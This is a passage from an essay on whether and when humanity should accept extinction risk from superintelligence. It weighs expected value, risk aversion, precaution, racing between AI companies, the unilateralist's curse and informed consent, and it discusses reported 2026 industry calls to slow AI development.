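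*On extinction risk over time and AI* reaches the stricter conclusion that people must draw the line now, because those who are open to arguments for risking extinction will be persuaded again and again. That is a fair warning about human weakness, but people could also accept one risk and set a fixed limit on all later ones. A limit of exactly zero is impossible to keep because, as Häggström points out, even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War.

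### Double or nothing

In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about repeated risk. At the time, Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major donor to effective altruism. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing.

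Bankman-Fried had just said that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. He wanted to be sure that the second Earth would double the total value, since people might have settled that planet anyway. Cowen assumed he was willing to keep playing, and Bankman-Fried didn't object. When Cowen suggested that this would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence."

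The table shows what happens to someone who accepts every round (own arithmetic).

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | about 6 in 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

Every round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, so a player who maximises that number never has a reason to stop. But the chance of losing everything approaches 100% as the rounds go on. Any plan to play a fixed number of rounds can be improved by adding one more, yet planning to play for ever is worse than not playing at all, so there is no best plan.

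A person can refuse even the first round and still reason by expected value. The round is worth playing only if the second Earth adds at least 96% as much value as the first (own arithmetic), and anyone who thinks keeping humanity going matters more than having a spare copy will value the second Earth at less than that. People who favour building superintelligence can also say that they want to play only once, but even one round of Cowen's game has a 49% chance of ending everything.

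A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). At the sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried would toss a coin over "the continued existence of life on earth". Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, set that remark beside his old exchange with Bankman-Fried. The fraud doesn't refute expected value, since the judge also objected that the money was "not his to use", and people can take risks with their own money. Still, it would be useful to know how the people building superintelligence would answer Cowen's question.

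### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

Some philosophers reject the rule of maximizing expected value. Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that a reasonable person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone justifies. Her example is a student who can train as a lawyer, with a 99% chance of a career worth 1, or as a musician, with a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure is worth 0. Music has the higher expected value, at 1 compared with 0.99, but she has only one life and may prefer the safer career.

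For a choice with two possible outcomes, Buchak's formula is

value = worse outcome + r(q) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where q is the probability of the better outcome. If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(q) = q², which lowers the value of music to 0.1 and that of law only to 0.98. She would still choose law if success in music were worth 90.

Such differences in caution matter most when people can't repeat a choice. Some people would take a guaranteed $4 over a single coin toss that pays $10 or nothing. Over a thousand rounds, nearly everyone would choose the tosses, because they would almost certainly end up with more money. An extinction risk can't average out this way.

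With extinction worth 0, a cautious decider builds the AI if r(1 − p) × W₁ is greater than W₀. For r(q) = q², the break-even risk is

1 − √(W₀/W₁)

instead of 1 − W₀/W₁. The table applies this to gains from earlier sections (own arithmetic). Its last column uses r(q) = q^2.5, which gives the worse half of outcomes nearly five times the weight of the better half. Buchak guesses that this is close to the limit of reasonable caution.

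| Gain if the AI works | Expected value | r(q) = q² | r(q) = q^2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No climate deaths (83 million prevented) | 1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate, γ = 2 | 29% | 16% | 13% |
| Life expectancy of 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% | 83% | 76% |

For small risks, this much caution cuts the acceptable level by 50–60%, a modest change compared with counting 10¹⁶ future people, which lowered it by a factor of about 1.2 million. Caution makes no difference if the only question is whether humanity survives. If AI raises the total chance of survival, it also raises the weight r that Buchak's theory gives that chance, however cautious the decider is. Caution therefore doesn't weaken the case for AI as protection against other extinction risks.

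Buchak adds that when we choose on behalf of people whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. For example, if the back seat belts in a shared car are broken, the driver needs his passengers' permission to drive anyway, but he doesn't need their permission to fix the belts and arrive late.

In her climate example, unrestricted emissions give future people a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and otherwise a gain of 500. Strict limits reduce the chance of disaster to 1% but remove the gain. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected value, at −25 compared with −100. With r(q) = q^2.5, the limits are better, at about −250 compared with −760 (own arithmetic). Anyone who uses this reasoning to demand strong action on climate should be just as cautious about an AI that might kill the same future people.

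The rule is hard to extend to the distant future. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* argues that nobody has found a suitable way to combine people's attitudes to risk when a choice also affects how many people will exist.

Caution can even favour extinction, because some futures might be worse. Suppose humanity's long future has a 70% chance of being worth 100 and a 30% chance of being so miserable that it is worth −100. Its expected value is 40, but with r(q) = q², Buchak's theory values it at −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, slightly worse than extinction at 0 (own arithmetic). The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that theories like Buchak's sometimes recommend bringing extinction forward. He expects many readers to blame this result on the way longtermists value the future, but he remains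 neutral himself. Buchak's theory is therefore a reliable argument against risky AI only for someone who considers extinction about the worst thing that could happen.

### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

Expected value has the opposite problem when a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss outweighs everything else. In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

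Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, thinks that we should build AI even if extinction is an infinite loss. Any plausible chance that AI will cause extinction would then outweigh every finite benefit, but humanity might also die out because it lacked the AI that could have saved it. Leben thinks that these two infinite losses cancel out, which leaves only the ordinary benefits of AI to consider.

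Treating extinction as an infinite loss doesn't settle whether the risk is justified, because a 50% chance of extinction and a 0.001% chance would then have the same expected value. If the loss is huge but finite, the probabilities matter, and the question is whether AI would raise or lower the total risk.

Finite numbers can cause nearly as much trouble. Häggström notes that some of Bostrom's estimates, which assume that people will colonise other galaxies or live as computer programs, are so large that an extinction risk of 1 in 10³⁰ would mean trillions of expected deaths. Acting on that figure would make it hard to justify even everyday activities such as crossing a street. Supporters of AI can use the same estimates to argue that even a minute chance of superintelligence making such a future possible could outweigh the lives of everyone alive today. *On two arguments for Fanaticism*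 (Russell, 2021) examines the view that such tiny chances should have this much influence.

Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every alternative also has a serious drawback. Suppose you are certain to get one good year of life. Someone offers to make the reward ten times as long if you accept a 1% reduction in your chance of getting it, and keeps repeating the offer. Each trade looks excellent. After 2,000 trades, you have less than a 1 in 500 million chance of an unimaginably long life, and otherwise you get nothing (own arithmetic).

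Beckstead and Thomas call you reckless if you accept every trade, and timid if at some point you refuse a tiny extra risk however large the reward. The only other option is to say that each trade is an improvement but the last position is worse than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Francis gives more everyday examples in a *Summary* of their paper. It would be timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shop, and reckless to borrow from a violent loan shark for a party you can pay for only if you win the lottery.

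Jones's planner can be reckless or timid, depending on γ. She is reckless when γ = 1, because she would accept almost any extinction risk for infinite wealth. She is timid when γ = 2, because she refuses any risk above 7.1% however rich people might become. Timidity seems less bad when everyone's life is at stake, but people who choose it can't also claim that a big enough benefit would justify any risk.

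Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold would avoid Pascal's problem, but it would also let a company divide a large risk into small pieces and ignore each of them. A thousand releases that each carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction would together carry a risk of 9.5% (own arithmetic).

Most published estimates of AI risk aren't tiny in Pascal's sense. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260, and people insure their homes against fire, which is less likely than that in any given year. Worry about tiny probabilities is a good reason to distrust arguments that depend on 10¹⁶ future people, but not to dismiss a 0.38% or 3% risk to people alive now.

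### The precautionary principle

The rules discussed so far need probabilities, and nobody has good ones for AI. *Maximin* works without them by picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, it is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth 7 or 6 with one worth 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, even if the 5 is very unlikely.

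The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) therefore limits it to cases that meet three conditions taken from John Rawls. People must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the options they reject must have unacceptable possible outcomes. He later added that the threats must be realistic. He thinks buying insurance fits this pattern.

AI meets the condition about probabilities better than climate change does, because expert estimates of its danger range from below 0.01% to 99%. When Gardiner wrote, the chances of abrupt climate change were unknown. That is still largely true of tipping points, but scientists have since narrowed the likely range of warming considerably.

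Gardiner argued that climate policy also met the condition about gains, because stabilising emissions would cost only about 2% of world output. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that such a loss would delay a doubling of American incomes from 2060 to 2062. For AI, whether the condition is met depends on the gain. People who are already comfortable don't need unlimited wealth, and the climate benefit of superintelligence is small if existing technology can solve most of the problem. But a woman dying of cancer has no acceptable minimum to fall back on, so a cure would matter a great deal to her. The principle therefore counts strongly against risking extinction for the climate, but much less clearly against risking it for medicine.

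Extinction from AI is obviously unacceptable, and so are some of the possible effects of warming. Hundreds of published AI researchers put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI at 10% or more, so the threat should count as credible, though Hattiangadi and colleagues would deny that it is realistic.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle would forbid both allowing a technology and banning it, because nearly every choice could harm somebody's health or the environment. Defenders reply that only severe and credible threats should trigger the principle, that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal, and that a precaution shouldn't increase the overall danger.

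This reply works well for climate change. Without superintelligence, the world might suffer terrible warming, but people would almost certainly survive and could keep cutting emissions. The reply works less well if the danger of not building AI is an engineered pandemic that kills everyone. Both choices then have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. People would have to estimate which choice made extinction more likely, even though their estimates would be poor.

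A rule called *minimax regret* also needs no probabilities but gives some weight to missed benefits. For each option, you work out the most you could lose compared with having chosen correctly, then pick the option where that loss is smallest. People lose W₀ if they build an AI that kills everyone, and miss out on W₁ − W₀ if they refuse one that would have worked. The rule therefore favours building only if AI would more than double the value of the world (own arithmetic). A stable climate would fall far short of that, but a life of 1,400 years would be enough for people who count only their own years.

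Buchak prefers her own theory to any version that applies only once a threshold is reached, because a small change in the evidence can then make a permitted action forbidden. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she adds that the best basis for precaution is concern about bad outcomes rather than a dislike of unknown probabilities. For AI, this means better estimates of the risk wouldn't remove the reason to be careful.

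### A 10% chance for everyone or certain death for 10%

Jones ends his first paper with a question that expected value doesn't settle: is a 10% chance that everybody dies worse than the certain death of 10% of the population? His planner treats the two as equally bad because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones notes that many people feel they are not equivalent, and that the acceptable extinction risk might be lower if those people are right.

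A 10% chance of losing everyone can seem worse than the certain death of 10% of people, most obviously because the certain loss would leave 90% to carry on. That matters more than the number of deaths to anyone who shares Parfit's view of extinction. Someone who counts only people alive now can also think the gamble worse if they are cautious in Buchak's sense. With r(q) = q², a 10% chance of losing everyone is as bad as the certain death of 19% of people. With r(q) = q^2.5, the figure is 23% (own arithmetic).

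There are also reasons to prefer the gamble. It has a 90% chance of killing nobody, whereas the alternative is certain to kill about 820 million people and leave most of the others grieving. The alternative may also be unfair, because the two choices are equally dangerous for each person only if a lottery decides who dies. If the victims are mostly old or poor, people in those groups face a risk much higher than 10%, and everyone else faces a lower one.

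A family of three can face a small version of the same choice. If each member has an independent 10% chance of dying, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them dies, but only a 0.1% chance that all three do. If they share a single 10% risk, they have a 90% chance of all surviving and a 10% chance of all dying (own arithmetic). Some parents take separate flights so that their children won't lose both of them in one crash, while others prefer to travel together.

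If the gamble instead carried a 9% chance that everyone dies, and the alternative were still a lottery that kills 10% of people, every living person would have a better chance of surviving the gamble. Anyone who still prefers the lottery is asking all of them to accept an extra percentage point of risk so that humanity is certain to continue. A mother might accept that for the sake of her grandchildren, but a man who cares only about his own survival would get nothing he values in return.

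## Why different deciders reach different answers

The break-even risks given so far mostly apply to an average person or a planner acting for everybody. People have different amounts to lose, so two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about whether to build it. Companies and governments also have interests of their own, and competition can lead all of them to take a risk that none would take without competitors.

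### Young and old

Suppose a successful superintelligence would give everyone alive today another 100 years of life. A person who cares only about the length of her own life would break even at an extinction risk of 40% (1 − 60/100) if she is 20 and has 60 years left, and at 91% if she is 80 and has nine years left. In the last two columns of the table, she also values humanity's survival as much as 100 or 1,000 years of her own life (own arithmetic).

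| Age | Years left without AI | Own life only | Humanity worth 100 years | Humanity worth 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 40% | 20% | 3.6% |
| 40 | 40 | 60% | 30% | 5.5% |
| 60 | 22 | 78% | 39% | 7.1% |
| 80 | 9 | 91% | 46% | 8.3% |

What people care about can matter more than their age. An 80-year-old who values humanity's survival at 1,000 years of her own life accepts much less risk than a 20-year-old who gives it no weight.

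If the 80-year-old counts two 20-year-old grandchildren as much as herself, the three have 129 years left in total, or 300 if the AI works. Her break-even risk then falls from 91% to 57%. If a 20-year-old does the same for two 80-year-old grandparents, the break-even risk rises from 40% to 74% (own arithmetic).

Age also affects how long people should want to wait. About 0.7% of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries would die during a ten-year delay, so waiting would help them if it lowered the extinction risk by one percentage point. More than half of 80-year-olds would die in that time. Even if the delay made AI perfectly safe, 80-year-olds who only want to be alive after a successful launch should prefer to wait only if launching now carried an extinction risk above 50% (own arithmetic).

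These numbers depend on gains in lifespan, so they don't apply to climate change. An 80-year-old won't live to see most of the warming that AI might prevent, so for her own sake she has almost no reason to accept any risk to prevent it. A 20-year-old would see more of the benefit but has more years to lose. If a stable climate were worth an extra six months of life to her, she would break even at an extinction risk of about 0.8% (this report's calculation).

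*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also discusses whether some people's years should count for more. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. This view would favour a later launch, because an early one might deprive young people of years that old people have already had. Bostrom rejects it, arguing that people tire of the illness and loneliness of old age rather than of life. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to live another year, but it doesn't measure how much anyone would value their 900th year.

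### Rich and poor

Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on faster growth, because extra consumption benefits them more. The table, calculated for this report, shows the highest yearly extinction risk worth taking for growth of 10% a year under his simpler model.

| Yearly consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| $40,000 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
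| $80,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| $400,000 | 1.2% | 0.14% | 0.015% |

Extending the table to the world's poorest people would be a mistake. At γ = 2, Jones's formula for well-being gives a negative value to the lives of people living on less than about $5,700 a year. This implies that most people in the world would be better off dead, which they plainly don't believe. Jones fitted the formula to the average American, and while he is probably right that the poor have more to gain from growth, we can't use it to work out how much more risk they should accept.

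Bostrom thinks people who are poor, sick or miserable should generally want an earlier launch of advanced AI. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off therefore has a reason to hurry. The poor also tend to have fewer years left. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, but poor countries have younger populations, so the average number of years people have left differs much less.

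All this assumes that the poor would share in the gains. If success would double a poor woman's well-being, she would break even at a 50% risk of extinction. If she had only a one in four chance of that gain, she would break even at 20% (own arithmetic). AI might also replace the cheap labour that her country sells abroad and leave her poorer, in which case she shouldn't accept any extinction risk for the sake of growth.

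The climate argument has a real advantage over the argument from growth because the climate benefit would be easier to share. Warming hurts the poor most, and cooling the planet for Switzerland would also cool it for Bangladesh. But the poor would also suffer most if AI added emissions without providing a remedy for warming.

### What is rational for one and bad for all

In Binder's model, anyone who faces more danger while waiting should launch sooner, and that includes governments. If m is the yearly risk of disaster while waiting and r is the yearly rate at which safety work lowers the AI risk, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to

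p = m/(m + r)

If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and the risk from launching AI falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait to launch AI until the AI risk is about 1%. But a government that fears nuclear war might face a 1% yearly risk of its own destruction. If it cares only about its own survival, it should launch AI when the AI risk is still about 9% (own arithmetic).

Binder noticed that better safety techniques could therefore make the world less safe. Suppose launching an AI carries a 12% extinction risk, so even this government holds back. Researchers then publish a technique that lowers the risk to 8%. The government launches, exposing everybody to an 8% risk they would otherwise have avoided, at least for a while. Safety research is still worth doing, but it needs to come with some limits on who can launch.

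### A company and its leaders

Shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company. Suppose a new AI system would double a company's value if it worked and make the world 2% better. The break-even extinction risk is 50% if only the company's value counts, but about 2% for humanity (own arithmetic). The two figures differ because the company receives a large share of the gain, while people outside it bear nearly all of the loss.

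Courts normally correct this by making companies pay for the harm they do. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone has an expected cost of $82 billion (own arithmetic). That is about what Anthropic raised when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But nobody could sue after extinction. Liability can discourage hacks and smaller disasters, which may make a larger one less likely. To make companies take extinction into account, governments would have to charge them for the risk beforehand, for example through compulsory insurance or required safety spending.

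The people who run AI companies would die along with everyone else, so they can't be indifferent to the risk. They are also rich, and Jones's model implies that rich people should be unusually cautious. They have acknowledged the danger, so ignorance doesn't explain their behaviour either. Häggström recalls that Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that in 2023 Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%.

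Häggström suggests four other explanations. Leaders may think that somebody else will build the AI if they don't, that humanity is safer if their own company builds it first, or that their engineers can handle the danger. They also face short-term market pressure. The belief that one's own company should be first has a long history. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI.

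Some motives are more personal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable 50 years ago. Someone with that history would understandably worry about delay. The same history gives other people a reason to check his judgement of the risk, as they would with anyone who badly wanted a treatment to work.

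### "If we don't, someone else will"

The argument that a rival would build dangerous AI anyway can be valid for a single company. If a rival is certain to build an AI with a 10% extinction risk, and your company could first build one with a 5% risk that makes the rival's unnecessary, then building yours halves the risk. This holds only if the rival would go ahead whatever you did, your system is safer, and it replaces the rival's. If both companies release their systems and the two risks are independent, the combined risk is 14.5% (own arithmetic).

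Suppose two companies both reason this way. Each thinks its own system would carry a 5% risk and the other's 10%, and only the first system finished will matter. Racing makes both companies less careful, which raises the risks to 6% and 12%. If each has an even chance of winning, joining the race seems to lower the risk from 10% to an average of 9%, so both join. But they can't both be the safer one. If each system would really have carried a 10% risk without the race, the race has raised it to 12%, when the two companies could have avoided the risk by stopping (own arithmetic).

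The argument therefore can't justify what all the companies do together, because each company can cite what the others are doing but the whole group has nobody else to cite. Häggström compares their behaviour to always betraying the other player in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. He says that explaining why a company races is not the same as excusing it.

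A company that stopped alone might achieve little, so we can demand less of any one company. But this also gives each company a strong duty to seek an agreement with the others. Executives who say they take the risk only because of competition should welcome a rule that also binds their competitors.

The usual objection to democracies refusing to build AI is that China wouldn't be bound by their decision. Amodei argues that authoritarian governments might then control AI. Häggström answers that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be any keener than American ones to destroy the world. That is a good reason to think an agreement is possible, but each side would still need a way to check that the other was complying.

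### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement describing this trap. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

On 12 September, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly. He was worried that AI had begun to help build its successors, and that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement.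 Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. Amodei added that some kinds of cooperation between companies would be legally difficult without government support, and that he didn't want training to stop altogether.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to let in evaluators as well. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns.

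Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. That accusation had some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States.

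Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's essay. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay calling for legislation. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, and he wants a regulator with the power to block dangerous training or releases. He thinks the rules should be compulsory because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

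Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety work hadn't progressed enough. The delay shows that a leading company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals. But even a 90-day wait is shorter than the 3.6 months recommended under Bostrom's main scenarios for an AGI with a 5% extinction risk.

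Suspicion of these proposals is reasonable. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he asked everyone to slow down. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, says that big companies could afford the rules but start-ups couldn't. Amodei answers that the law should apply only to companies building the most advanced models. A rule that suits Anthropic could still be good, but people without a stake in the company should decide whether it is.

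In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right that the risk isn't fixed, and a break-even figure can make it look fixed. But some risk remains after developers have done all they are willing to do, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that when Anthropic competes to set a good example, it also encourages others to race.

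### The unilateralist's curse

Even without the profit motive, a group of well-meaning people can take too many risks. In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when several people or organisations can each act alone in a way that affects everyone. The most optimistic of them then decides for all, and is often the one who has made a mistake.

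In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the dangers are too great, but one disagrees and starts spraying, so every country gets a cooler planet and whatever side effects come with it.

Suppose that launching an AI is too dangerous, and that each of ten developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the risk acceptable. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

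1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The figure would be 19% with two developers and 88% with twenty (own arithmetic). This is a reason to reach an agreement while only a few companies can build the most advanced systems.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. People can follow it by sharing evidence and discussing the decision before anyone acts, or by following the group's judgement, for example by voting. If the ten developers went ahead only when at least six judged the risk acceptable, the chance of a wrong launch would fall from 65% to about 1 in 6,800 (own arithmetic).

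When developers can't discuss the decision or vote on it, each can still ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour of launching. Suppose there are ten developers, each of whom judges correctly 90% of the time, and one of them initially thinks the AI is equally likely to be acceptable or too dangerous. Its decision to launch makes a difference only if the other nine have refused. If they refused because of their own independent judgements, the odds are about 43 million to one that it is wrong (own arithmetic).

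These figures depend heavily on the companies making mistakes independently, but AI companies read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and stand to profit from the same conclusion. If all ten would make the same mistake, the chance of a wrong launch is 10% with or without a vote. Adding outsiders with different interests would improve the decision more than adding another AI company.

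Conformity can also stop the one person who is right from acting. Scientists and whistleblowers have often done good by ignoring what their colleagues thought, and a group that dislikes change may need somebody willing to act alone. This objection is weaker when the action can't be undone, because a group that wrongly refuses to launch an AI can still launch it later.

Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. If the AI were safe and each of the ten developers had an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them blocked it. If one did, some people would die waiting for a cure that the AI could have helped find.

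## Who may take the risk on everyone's behalf

Although giving every developer a veto could block a safe AI, medicine does give every patient a veto. A surgeon who is certain an operation would help must still explain the risks to the patient and stop if she says no. This is *informed consent*, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out, it lets one non-expert overrule many experts. The people whose lives a dangerous AI would put at risk have no such veto.

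### Why consent doesn't scale up

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes what would happen if everybody had to agree to every risk that others impose on them. You could stop your neighbours from driving, because they might run you over, and they could stop you from heating your house with coal, because the smoke harms their health. He calls the result a "society of stalemates". Under that rule, if one person in a million refused all risk from AI, about 8,200 people would veto it (own arithmetic).

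Hansson also rejects the compromise of giving people a say but no veto. Häggström quotes him as arguing that anything short of a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" and so isn't informed consent. Requiring everyone's informed consent would block nearly every large project, including the ones that made the world richer and healthier, but a weaker requirement would expose some people to risks they have refused.

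Informed consent also comes late in the process, when people can only accept or refuse a finished proposal, even if they would have preferred a different one. Someone asked to choose between superintelligence and 2.8°C of warming might have preferred specialised AI and cheap clean power.

In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong examines two weaker kinds of consent. One is *implied consent*, which means inferring what people would accept from what they already do. Jones's model relies on something like it, since economists base their $10 million value for preventing a death largely on the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs. Wong doubts that we can infer what people would accept in politics from their choices in a market, and warns that this method leaves the decision to the experts who do the inferring. A roofer who risks a fall for better pay can leave the job, and his agreement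 to risk his own life doesn't allow a company to take the same risk with his children's lives.

*Hypothetical consent* is what people would agree to if they were reasonable and well informed. It is convenient because nobody has to collect it, but that also makes it suspicious. If the gamble is reasonable, the reasons for it already justify it, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing. Wong also doubts that people with very different religions and ideas of a good life would reach the same agreement.

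Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't suit AI, but he still thinks companies need collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks they would need this even if their plans succeeded, because AI would still transform work and the rest of society. In 2025, he saw no elections of this kind and no electorate that understood the risk.

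Elections are a workable substitute for getting the consent of all eight billion people, but they would still expose many people to the risk without their agreement. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk (own arithmetic). A 51% majority would also impose the risk on the other 49%. Democracies often impose decisions on a minority, but the losing side can usually try to reverse them at the next election, which would be impossible after extinction.

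### A fair share of the gains

Hansson himself starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people, and asks what could override it. A greater total benefit isn't enough, because a factory could then endanger its neighbours for the sake of customers elsewhere. But requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict, because strangers could then not drive near you unless their journeys benefited you. He therefore judges risks as a system. Strangers may drive near you because you may drive near them. You may have to live near a factory whose products you never use because somebody else lives near one that supplies you.

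Under Hansson's rule, nobody should face a risk unless it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. A system can benefit everyone and still be unfair, for example if one class does all the dangerous work and ends up barely better off than it would be outside society.

Suppose that building an AI carries a 10% risk of human extinction, that everyone has 40 years left to live, and that success would give half of humanity 20 more years and the other half none. Average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 45, so a planner who counts only years would go ahead. But it would fall to 36 for the half who gain nothing. If success instead gave everyone ten more years, each person's remaining life expectancy would be 45 (own arithmetic). Only this second gamble could pass Hansson's rule.

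Hansson adds that it matters who takes the risk and why. Risking your own life to make a fortune is different from risking someone else's life to make one. He observes that supporters of nuclear power tend to emphasize how small the risk is, while opponents object to the act of taking it. People argue about AI in much the same way, and a better estimate of the extinction risk won't satisfy people who object that they were never asked.

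### Two tests of whether anyone could object

*Contractualism*, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, makes the idea of hypothetical consent more precise. An action is right if you could justify it to each person it affects, and small benefits to many people don't add up to outweigh one person's great loss. So it would be wrong to let one person die to spare any number of others a headache. When the outcome is uncertain, you can consider each person's position before anyone knows who will lose (the *ex ante* test) or the position of those who do lose (the *ex post* test).

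Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the *ex ante* test with an imagined case in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, supposes that full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg 8. The second vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, so Frick would use it. The *ex post* test favours the first vaccine, because about 1,000 children would die with the second, and each of them would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

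The *ex ante* test can permit a surprisingly high extinction risk from an AI that lengthens lives. In the earlier example, a superintelligence would leave everybody with 100 years to live, when a 20-year-old has 60 left without it and an 80-year-old has nine. At an extinction risk of 50%, the young person would lose ten expected years and the old person would gain 41. Contractualists satisfy the strongest individual claim, which here is the old person's, so they would build the AI despite the young person's loss, even though their theory can sound as if it gives everyone a veto. If they measured claims only in years, they would accept a risk of up to about 65%, where the two claims are equal (own arithmetic). Someone who thinks that young people have a stronger claim to each year would accept less risk.

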